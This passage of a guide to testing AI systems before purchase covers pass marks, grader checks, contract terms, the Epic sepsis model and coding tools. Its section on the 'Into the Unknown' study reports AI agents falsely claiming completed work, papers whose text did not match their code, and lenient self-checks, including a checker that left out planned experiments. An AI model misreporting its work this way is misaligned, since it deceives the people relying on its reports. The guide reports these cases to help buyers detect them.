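| Conditions | The version and settings that Larch will supply, with one attempt per lease and a limit of two minutes and 40 cents. A refusal or failed request counts as 2 points |
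| Judges | Two accountants work separately from a list of facts that they drew up before seeing the summaries. A third settles disagreements |

The weights are based on what the firm estimates it costs to correct each mistake: on average, $500 for a wrong amount, $250 for a missed option and $50 for a smaller mistake. One point therefore represents $50. An accountant's summary of a lease takes about an hour and costs $80. If the system averages one point per lease, it saves the firm about $30 per lease before Larch's fee, and at 1.6 points it saves nothing. A refusal costs the firm the $80 it had hoped to save, which is 1.6 points, rounded up to 2.

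The threshold has two parts because an average can hide a dangerous pattern. Suppose Larch-2 and a rival each summarise the same 200 typed leases:

| | 10-point mistakes | 5-point mistakes | 1-point mistakes | All mistakes | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch-2 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 112 | 0.85 |
| Rival | 15 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 0.83 |

A simple count of mistakes would make the rival look five times better. On harm points the two are almost level, and both are under the limit of 1. But if the rival's 15 serious mistakes are in 15 different summaries, 7.5% of its summaries contain one, and it fails the 2% limit. The firm included that limit because a wrong figure in filed accounts could lose it a client, and the $500 doesn't cover that loss. The firm also needs to test enough leases that the result doesn't depend on luck.

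Before signing, the firm should try the scoring on about 20 summaries written by its own staff. If the two accountants often disagree, the definitions need more work. The trial also gives a rough idea of how well people do the job. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a system for finding signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers. Its officials told GAO that they did so because the system did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost. A buyer who knows how well her current method works can require the new system to beat it by a stated amount.

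### US rules on testing

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, which instructs federal agencies on buying AI. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the memorandum tells agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract and to make sure they can monitor a system afterwards. In independent evaluations, agencies should use data that the supplier cannot see and that is as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. They must also include appropriate terms on testing in their contracts. OMB strongly encourages them to base requirements on the outcomes they want. Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to update their own policies, and GAO still treated the memorandum as current guidance in April 2026.

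GSA has written a standard clause for contracts that involve large language models. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the final clause on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It is a class deviation, meaning GSA is departing from its own purchasing regulation for a whole class of contracts. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment.

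FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes terms that let the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chooses, and suspend use of the model at any time. The supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty. These terms set no pass mark, so an agency that needs 98% of its benefit letters to be correct still has to write that into its order.

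The engineering association IEEE has a standard for buying AI systems, IEEE 3119-2025, but it is voluntary and binds a supplier only if the buyer writes it into the contract. Kuehnert and colleagues group IEEE's work on procurement with reforms that emphasise structured documentation and disclosure. Judging by the FactSheets, a buyer who relies on such documents will also need tests.

### What suppliers objected to

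GSA's first draft met strong opposition. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for the developer of the underlying model, although its only agreement with that developer was a standard online contract it could not negotiate.

The June draft was narrower but still drew objections. PSC, an association of government contractors, welcomed several changes but called the obligations on developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", which required models to be truthful and politically neutral.

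GSA's reply can be seen in the final text, which Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares with the June draft:

| Subject of the objection | Final clause |
|---|---|
| Suppliers that use AI only in their own offices | The clause generally exempts them |
| Responsibility for other companies' models | Obligations pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, but the main supplier remains responsible |
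| Open models | Suppliers need not pass foreign-control rules on to fully open models, but models that publish only their weights get no such exemption |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Suppliers must make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Priority over suppliers' commercial terms | The clause still overrides them |

One change went against suppliers. According to FedScoop, the June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, but the final clause doesn't tie suspension to performance.

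The hardest objection to resolve is about who is responsible for other companies' models. A supplier that rents a model may not learn that the developer has changed it. But the agency has a contract only with the supplier, so if the supplier isn't responsible, the agency may have no one to hold accountable. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) therefore advises suppliers to write information-sharing duties into their own agreements with model providers. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. An acceptance test avoids part of the problem because it checks the complete system, so the buyer doesn't need to know which company caused a failure.

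### Terms that decide later disputes

**Versions and updates.** An acceptance test is of little use if the supplier can replace the model the next day. The safest contract term freezes the version, so that the supplier may not change it without the buyer's consent. A supplier that rents its model may be unable to promise this, so the buyer needs notice of updates and time to test the new version while the old one is still running. In *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft that the final clause replaced, GSA asked suppliers to make reasonable efforts to provide 30 days of overlap for major versions and 15 for minor ones.

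The overlap has to be longer than the test. If the accounting firm's two accountants each mark all 200 summaries, at 20 minutes per summary, marking takes about nine working days. An overlap of fifteen calendar days would leave almost no time to settle disagreements. The contract should also define an update broadly enough to include new safeguards, different built-in instructions and a change of host, and state that it takes priority over the supplier's online terms, which may allow changes at any time.

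**Access for testers.** The buyer should have the right to bring in a third-party evaluator to test the same service that the buyer's staff use. GSA's March draft required suppliers to provide tools for running the government's benchmarks automatically on the live system. Records help the tester find out why a system failed. According to MeriTalk, the final clause requires that if a system works through intermediate steps, such as looking up documents, a summary of its recorded steps must be available for audit. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

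**Secrecy of test data.** If the buyer has to send test cases to the supplier's servers, the contract should forbid the supplier to train on them, look at them or keep them afterwards. The March draft went further by freeing the government from any obligation to disclose its test data or methods. This protects the test, but it prevents the supplier from correcting faults or challenging marks it can't see. A fairer arrangement is to give the supplier the scoring rules and some practice cases in advance, keep the real cases secret, and let an independent person review any marks the supplier disputes.

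**Retesting.** If a bad system has a 10% chance of passing by luck, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts, require the supplier to explain its fixes before each retest, and use new cases every time. It should also say who pays, since charging the supplier, as the Army did, discourages it from entering a system that isn't ready. The buyer also needs the right to repeat the test after acceptance, which FEMA lacked for its planning system.

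**Remedies.** The contract should state what happens after each possible result. The Army's sliding price is a good model for a near miss, with rejection below a fixed minimum. Leaving a system also costs money, since the buyer has to move data and retrain staff. FedScoop reports that after a termination for cause, the GSA clause caps the supplier's liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the supplier would pay at most $100,000. An agency that expects removal to cost more should keep its old system running until the new one has passed.

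## Designing and running the acceptance test

Suppose the accounting firm wants Larch-2 to draft its clients' quarterly sales-tax returns. Preparing a return by hand costs the firm $80. With Larch-2, checking each draft would cost $20, and correcting a wrong one would cost another $300 on average. Before paying Larch, the firm would save nothing if 80% of the drafts were right (80 − 20 − 0.2 × 300 = 0) and $30 per return if 90% were right, as Larch claims. The firm therefore wants a test that a 90% system will nearly always pass and an 80% system will nearly always fail.

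### Drawing the tasks

The firm filed 2,400 quarterly returns last year, four for each of 600 clients. A computer picks clients at random, then one return at random from each. Taking only one return per client keeps the tasks close to independent.

A firm in a hurry might test the system on cases it already had, such as a folder of awkward returns used to train new staff. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on statistical testing of AI systems, warns that existing test cases often don't match the mix of cases that occur in use. Larch-2's success rate on awkward returns would be a poor guide to its success rate on ordinary ones.

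Letting the supplier choose the cases is worse. Suppose Larch-2 gets 90% of returns right when the invoices are typed, but only 50% when they are handwritten. If three-quarters of the firm's clients send typed invoices, the overall rate is 80%. But if Larch picked only clients with typed invoices for a pilot, Larch-2 would score 90%. Larch might have chosen those clients only because they were the easiest to set up.

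The filed returns can serve as an answer key, but some will contain mistakes, so an accountant prepares each one again before the test. The firm gives Larch 20 other returns for practice and keeps the test returns secret until test day. It can also send Larch a cryptographic hash of the task list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. After the test, Larch can use the code to check that nobody swapped the tasks.

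### Fixing the pass mark

The supplier's risk is the chance that the test rejects a good system, here one with a true success rate of 90%. The buyer's risk is the chance that it passes a bad one, here one with a true success rate of 80%. Raising the pass mark lowers the buyer's risk but raises the supplier's. The firm needs more tasks to lower both.

Factories solved this problem long ago for batches of parts. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes choosing two quality levels, deciding how often each should pass, and solving for the sample size and the number of failures to allow. If both risks should be about 5%, an approximate formula for the number of tasks is

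n = (1.645 × (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 133

A system with a 90% success rate gets 119.7 of 133 tasks right on average. The pass mark is 1.645 standard deviations below that, or 119.7 − 5.7 = 114.

The exact binomial calculation gives a supplier's risk of 4.2% and a buyer's risk of 5.8%. With 135 tasks and a pass mark of 116, both would be just under 5%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

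Plotting the chance of passing against the true success rate gives a curve that textbooks such as *Attribute Sampling Plans* call the operating characteristic curve. The table gives points on the curves for the firm's test and for a smaller test of 30 tasks whose pass mark is almost the same percentage.

| True success rate | Chance of passing: 114 of 133 | Chance of passing: 26 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
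| 75% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 80% | 5.8% | 26% |
| 82% | 16% | 35% |
| 85% | 47% | 52% |
| 88% | 83% | 71% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

With 30 tasks, the test passes a quarter of the systems that the firm should reject and fails nearly a fifth of those it should accept. Changing the pass mark reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Raising it to 28 cuts the buyer's risk to 4.4%, but a 90% system would then fail 59% of the time. Lowering it to 24 cuts the supplier's risk to 2.6%, but an 80% system would then pass 61% of the time.

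Even with 133 tasks, an 85% system has about an even chance of passing. The firm can tolerate this because such a system would save it $15 per return before Larch's fee, so neither accepting nor rejecting it would be a disaster. To distinguish 90% from 85% as reliably as it now distinguishes 90% from 80%, the firm would need about 470 tasks.

The two risks don't have to be equal. If buying a bad system would cost far more than rejecting a good one, the firm could raise the mark to 117, which gives a buyer's risk of 1.1% and a supplier's risk of 18%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under regulation, protects only against accepting a bad system. A regulator publicly fixes a tolerated failure rate in advance, and a system passes only if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is no higher than that. With a tolerated rate of 20% and 95% confidence,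 the mark for 133 tasks would be 115. A system that completes 90% of tasks would then fail the test 7% of the time, and a supplier who wanted better odds would have to ask for more tasks.

There is little direct evidence on how well buyers do with such methods. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) applied a sampling-based method to AI products and showed the results to four practitioners, who found it suitable. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that buyers who use the method choose better systems.

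### Checking the graders

The firm calls a draft right if every figure on the return matches the key to the dollar. Most real tasks take more judgement to grade, and graders who miss mistakes make a bad system look better than it is. If the firm's graders overlook one wrong draft in six, a system that gets 80% of drafts right will appear to get 83.3% right, and its chance of passing will rise from 6% to 27%.

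A firm can measure how often its graders miss mistakes by planting some in the work they check. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports a similar test of AI checkers, which measured how many known errors they found in policy research papers. The first reasoning models found about 30%, the best model by February 2026 found five in six, and one model in July found 99%. Each paper contained only one error, and policy research has its own typical mistakes, so the firm can't assume that the same checker would do as well on tax returns.

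The firm therefore adds 40 returns prepared by its own staff and plants an error in 20 of them. Two accountants each mark all 173 returns independently, and a third settles disagreements. If they catch all 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so the firm can use this check to identify poor graders but not to prove that good ones are nearly perfect. The 20 returns without planted errors show how often the graders reject correct work.

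The added returns also help hide whose work is being graded. Graders who know which supplier they are marking may be kinder to one they like or one their manager has already chosen. If every return has the same layout and no name on it, they can't tell Larch-2's work from a colleague's. They also shouldn't see the running total, because someone who knows that Larch-2 needs one more pass may mark the next doubtful return differently.

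Graders should look at the work itself as well as the supplier's account of it. In one study, 936 AI agents each wrote a research paper. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that running the code and data revealed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. For a tax return, this would mean recalculating the total from the invoices.

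### Running the test

Before test day, both sides sign and date a page that sets out the number of tasks, the pass mark, the scoring rules and how to handle refusals and crashes. The firm's own staff then run the test on the service they would be buying, with the version and settings in the contract. Larch's engineers may watch, but they may not tidy up invoices or restart a failed draft unless the rules allow it.

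The firm saves every draft, error message and mark. If something outside the system breaks, such as the firm's internet connection, the firm reruns the affected tasks whether or not Larch-2 was doing well. It then counts the passes and applies the signed rule.

### Rare and serious failures

A success rate gives every wrong draft equal weight, but a draft containing another client's figures would be much worse than the others because the firm could lose both clients. The firm wants good evidence that Larch-2 makes this error in fewer than 1% of drafts.

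To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the firm needs 299 independent drafts without a failure, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 5%. It already has 133 drafts from the main test, so it needs 166 more. A program can check these by matching each figure to the client's own folder, so the accountants don't have to mark them.

This test is hard on the supplier. A system that made the mistake once in 1,000 drafts would be ten times better than the firm requires, but it would still fail 26% of the time. The firm could allow one failure by testing 473 drafts, but it would have to choose this plan before testing starts.

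The calculation is valid only if the drafts are independent. Suppose the firm saves effort by running 30 returns ten times each. If the failure depends on something in the client's folder, such as two companies with similar names, the firm may have only 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

An unrepresentative sample causes a similar problem. If the mix-up happens only at the end of the financial year, when staff upload several clients' files together, a test on drafts from the spring will miss it, however many drafts it includes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical limits on how likely an AI agent is to complete a dangerous task, warns that such limits hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. The firm should therefore write its assumptions next to the result, for example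 "below 1% for last year's mix of clients, one return at a time".

### Stopping early

Long tests are expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing AI agents, estimates that a complex task costs $5 to $15 per run with a leading model. At that price, running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

A sequential test can save part of this by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The usual method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each task, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far are from a 90% system than from an 80% one. A correct draft multiplies this ratio by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. To keep the risk of each kind of error at about 5%, the tester passes Larch-2 when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and fails it when the ratio drops to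 1/19.

The firm can do this with a running score that starts at zero, adds 1 for each right draft and subtracts 5.9 for each wrong one. Larch-2 passes if the score reaches +25 and fails if it falls to −25 or below. It could pass after only 25 drafts if all were right.

Wald's formulas, which slightly underestimate the test's length, give an average of about 72 tasks for a 90% system and 60 for an 80% system, instead of 133. A system of about 85% would need about 106 on average, and some tests would run much longer, so the contract needs a maximum number of tasks. If the firm treats an undecided result at the maximum as a failure, the limit increases the supplier's risk but not the buyer's.

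Some published savings are larger. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut trials by 78%, probably because the agents in those experiments were well away from the pass mark. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that sequential testing needs about 58 sessions, instead of 184, to tell a 95% success rate from an 85% one. But the 184 comes from a cautious formula that doesn't account for how little scores vary at such high success rates. The formula used for the firm's test gives about 90, so the saving is closer to a third.

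The firm must set the stopping rule before the test starts. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out that neither kind of guarantee holds if a team watches the results and stops when they look good. Suppose the firm planned 133 tasks but stopped after 30 because Larch-2 had 26 right. If the firm would always stop there and pass a system with 26 or more right, a system that gets 80% of tasks right would have at least a 26% chance of passing. A sequential test also needs tasks in random order, since a run of easy returns at the start could end it too soon.

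### A result close to the pass mark

Suppose Larch-2 gets 115 of the 133 returns right. It passes and the firm has to pay, but the 95% range for its true success rate runs from about 80% to 91%. With 113 right, it would have failed on nearly the same evidence. Any pass mark has this problem, so the two sides should agree beforehand what happens when a score is close to it.

One option is to run a second batch of tasks if the first result is close. Larch-2 passes outright with 119 or more and fails outright with 108 or fewer. Any score in between leads to another 133 new tasks, and Larch-2 then needs 228 of the combined 266 to pass. This cuts both risks to under 1.5%. The second batch would be necessary about a third of the time, whether the true rate was 80% or 90%. Bhardwaj proposes "inconclusive" as a formal third verdict for AI agents. That verdict describes the evidence accurately, but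 a contract also has to specify who pays for the extra tests and which system the buyer uses in the meantime.

A close result also makes disputes over marks more likely. If Larch-2 scores 113 and Larch disputes only the failures, the total can only go up. A fair review rechecks a sample of the passes too, and the reviewer shouldn't know whether changing a mark would raise or lower the total.

### How a bad system can still pass

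Several common shortcuts would remove most of the benefit of choosing 133 tasks. The table gives the chance that an 80% system passes under each shortcut.

| What happens | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| The firm follows the plan | 6% |
| Larch gets three attempts, each with new tasks | 16% |
| The firm forgives a shortfall of up to four tasks | 25% |
| The graders miss one wrong draft in six | 27% |
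| Larch picks only clients with typed invoices | 96% |

A buyer who would forgive a shortfall of four passes has in effect set the mark at 110, which an 80% system reaches a quarter of the time. Forgiving the shortfall can seem reasonable when Larch-2 has 110, everyone has worked hard, and four tasks are only 3% of the total. But if the firm could accept a worse system, it should have used a lower figure than 80% when it planned the test.

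Repeating the test with the same tasks is riskier than repeating it with new ones. A system that is right 80% of the time typically gets 106 of the 133 tasks right. If Larch sees the 27 failures, it needs to fix only eight of them to reach 114. It could do this with a few special instructions for those clients, and Larch-2 would still get about 80% of other returns right. Larch's engineers may believe they have made a general improvement, but the firm can check whether they have only by drawing new tasks.

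### Research papers judged against scientists' own conditions

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in a way that resembles an acceptance test. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, recruited ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents then each attempted all 15, with no time limit and up to five rounds to check and improve their work.

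None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. The conditions fell into three groups, and this table shows how many papers met all the conditions in each group.

| Group of conditions | Papers that met all of them |
|---|---|
| Integrity, such as reporting only work that the agent did | 21 |
| Completeness, such as supplying the required records | 1 |
| The scientist's standard for success | 0 |

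The agents could read all the conditions before they started, so hidden requirements can't explain the failures. An AI model had drafted the conditions from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Several edits made vague requirements testable. For example, one draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, while the final version required it on at least four, with no more than half the measurements that the older methods needed.

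The zero partly reflects how strict the rule was. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, met 84% of the conditions on completeness and success. If a task had 30 conditions and Astra met each one independently with that probability, it would meet all 30 about once in 200 attempts. When Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90% of the conditions, four of Astra's 15 papers qualified, as did eight from other agents.

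Graders also found the required files or records inadequate for 128 papers, while 83 papers missed the scientist's scientific targets. A buyer who copies this design should separate the conditions that are grounds for rejection from those that are only preferences. Some records belong in the first group, such as the required dated plan written before the experiments. Without it, nobody can tell whether an agent chose its goals after seeing the results.

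The integrity failures are harder to excuse. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed work. Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a program to confirm that its experiments were complete. The program reported that all 41 were complete, but it had taken its list from the experiments already scheduled, which left out four that the agent had planned. A buyer should build her checklist from the contract, since a supplier's log won't include work that the supplier never started.

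GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including its own. It graded each paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if it was marked as met in at least three of the four runs. Lee and colleagues checked this grading in two ways.

They first asked the original scientists to review papers by three of the other agents, without knowing which agent had written which. The scientists made 41 judgements about whether the papers met the goal, and the AI judge agreed with all of them. Among the scientists' comments that the conditions covered, the judge agreed with about 80% of those on major weaknesses, but only about 69% of those on scientific quality and impact. The complete agreement on the goal is reassuring, though the same scientists had approved the conditions. Since no paper met every condition, the comparison can't show whether the judge would recognise one that did.

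The second check measured how consistently a judge graded the same paper across four runs. Astra's runs all gave the same overall grade on 86.5% of 52 papers, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's runs disagreed about whether one paper met all the conditions, so at least one run apparently passed it. The finding that zero papers passed therefore depends slightly on the choice of judge and the voting rule, but a different judge would be unlikely to pass many.

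The scientists reviewed none of Astra's papers, so nobody has checked whether Astra scored its own papers too generously. Generous scoring could have affected the integrity scores, where Astra came first with 11 clean papers out of 15. It can't explain the overall zero, because it would have raised Astra's score.

The number of problems limits the conclusion more than the judge does. With zero passes out of 15, any one agent could still have a true success rate of up to 18%. Pooling all 135 results does little to narrow that range, because all nine agents worked on the same 15 problems.

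A smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reached a similar result without fixing the conditions first. The researchers who wrote two unpublished papers reviewed agents' attempts at the same research. They scored the attempts 2 and 1 on a six-point scale and rejected both. Reviewers who judge afterwards can object to problems that nobody thought to write down, such as impenetrable prose, but a supplier could fairly complain that it never knew the standard. A buyer can base payment on written conditions and separately collect reviewers' general impressions to improve the next contract.

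GPT-6 Astra does far better on another test that scientists helped to write. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* lists it at 68.1% on 70 tasks. According to Lee and colleagues, these tasks are workflows that the scientists had already run in their own research, each with a known solution and automatic checks. A laboratory that wants help with established procedures could reasonably use 68% as a first estimate of the agent's success rate. A laboratory that wants an agent to carry out new research and write it up unaided should expect most attempts to fail its acceptance conditions.

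## When a system does worse in use than in the published tests

Many buyers rely on the developer's figures and never run an acceptance test. Some later find that the system does much worse for them. The figures may still be sound. The buyer may have harder cases, define success differently, or use the system in ways the tests did not cover.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems makes record-keeping software that more than half of US hospitals used in 2021. The company also offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, released in 2018.

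Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where it had an AUC of 0.63. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US heart and lung institute that funded the research, reports that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of patients. According to Fierce Healthcare, 12% of the alerts were correct. The summary also calls the model 63% effective at detecting sepsis, which misreads the AUC. The model detected only 33%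 of cases at the hospital's threshold.

Much of the dispute was about what counts as predicting sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little use to a hospital, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. Under that definition, a model that recognises sepsis when the doctor does can score well without telling the doctor anything new.

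Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. The choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases. The tuning objection is more reasonable, although Michigan's own hospital used the same threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range.

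Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers criticized the model for identifying only 7% of patients with sepsis whom a clinician had missed. Since 183 is 7% of all 2,552 cases, the two sides were almost certainly describing the same result.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* supports Michigan's result. It combined three outside studies of the first version and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explains almost none of the variation between sites, so the average is a poor guide to how well the system will perform at any one hospital.

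### Why a rarer condition means less precision

A model's precision depends on how common the condition is as well as on the model:

precision = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

Here s is the sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, c is the specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who do not trigger one, and p is the share of all patients who develop sepsis. Suppose four hospitals each use a model with 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity on 10,000 patients.

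| Share of patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 540 | 53% |
| 5% | 300 | 570 | 34% |
| 2% | 120 | 588 | 17% |
| 1% | 60 | 594 | 9% |

False alarms hardly change, because nearly all patients in every hospital do not have sepsis. Correct alerts fall in proportion to the number of cases. The supplier could truthfully quote the same sensitivity and specificity to all four hospitals, but nurses at the last one would find that ten out of eleven alerts were wrong.

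Real hospitals show the same effect. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each one to catch 60% of cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but a precision of only 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 0.85 and a precision of 26%. Only 1.8% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4% of Oregon's. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, MetroHealth's precision would have been about 50% at the same sensitivity and specificity.

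A buyer can do this calculation before she pays. She needs the supplier's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold she will use, and a count of her own cases. The result is only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity can also change with a different group of patients.

### One model, nine results

Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, with a new algorithm and an option to retrain it on each hospital's own records. Epic gave Wong and colleagues its accuracy figures in a video meeting. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrained copy at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the standard copy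 at three other hospitals in the Boston area.

| Source | What the test covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | Three sites | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Wong and colleagues | One result per stay, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Sepsis as defined for hospital quality reports | 0.94 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Sepsis as defined for clinical research | 0.89 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Sepsis as defined for public health statistics | 0.85 |
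| Dutta and colleagues | Research definition, only patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | One result per stay | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Hourly results, for sepsis in the next eight hours | 0.62 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Hourly results, with alerts muted for eight hours after each alert | 0.53 |

At Mass General Brigham, changing only the definition moved the AUC by nine points for the same model and patients. The choice of patients mattered more, as the AUC was 14 points lower among patients admitted from the emergency department than among all patients. About two-thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, very few of whom had sepsis. A model can easily give such people low scores, which raises its AUC. A hospital that wants the model for its wards should therefore ask for results from ward patients.

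Tuttle and colleagues' figures depend on whether results are counted per hospital stay or per hour. Precision was 14.5% per stay, or about six false alarms for each correct alert, but only 4% per hour, or 24 false alarms for each correct alert. For each patient who developed sepsis, the per-stay result uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. The hourly results are closer to what a nurse sees, because nurses have to respond to each alert when it arrives.

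Staff often mute alerts they think are false, so an early false alarm can silence a later correct one. This is probably why muting reduced the AUC almost to the level of guessing. Users' behaviour can also make a model look better. Under the research definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff order cultures and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts staff to do both can help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk but found that recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched versions.

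The second version was still an improvement. Wong and colleagues ran the old version silently on the same patients, and the new one did better at all four sites, with precision of 13% to 26%, up from 7% to 14%. But their figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases were in this group. The model warned staff of 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases.

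None of these results shows whether the alerts saved lives. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and even an accurate model might not improve survival if doctors were already treating the patients it flagged.

### More code, few more releases

Software companies have seen a similar gap between what a tool does and what its buyer wants. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

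| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A supplier's claim that its tools raise coding activity by 180% and a customer's complaint that it releases only 30% more software could therefore both be accurate.

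Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose the two matter equally in one stage of production and both start at 1. Output is then

(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

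where A is the AI's output and H is human effort. Doubling A raises the stage's output by 21%, but even an unlimited amount of AI output could not raise it by more than 26%. Software passes through several such stages, so the gain can shrink at each.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which.

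Nobody assigned the tools at random, so some developers may have adopted them just as they were about to get busier. The matching and a check using non-AI coding tools make this less likely to explain the whole effect. A bigger limitation for most corporate buyers is that the study does not cover software that companies write for internal use. The gains were larger for less active developers, so a company whose developers are already very productive should probably expect smaller gains than the average.

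Even 30% more releases could easily be worth the price of a subscription. But a company that wants a larger increase may have to find more reviewers itself, because the supplier can't fix a staff shortage at the customer.

### What the buyer can do

Suppose the accounting firm accepted Larch-2 when it got 90% of draft tax returns right. The firm then takes on many small shops that write their invoices by hand, and its accountants start to complain about errors. Complaints don't show how common the errors are, so the firm checks a new random sample of drafts and finds that 80% are right.

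The firm next reruns the tasks from its acceptance test. If the score had fallen there too, the likely cause would be a change to the service, such as a silent update. The score is still about 90%, so the firm compares results by type of invoice. The savings in this table are before Larch's fee and use the same costs as the acceptance test.

| Invoices | Drafts right | Saving per return | Share at acceptance | Share now |
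|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 95% | $45 | 80% | 40% |
| Handwritten | 70% | −$30 | 20% | 60% |
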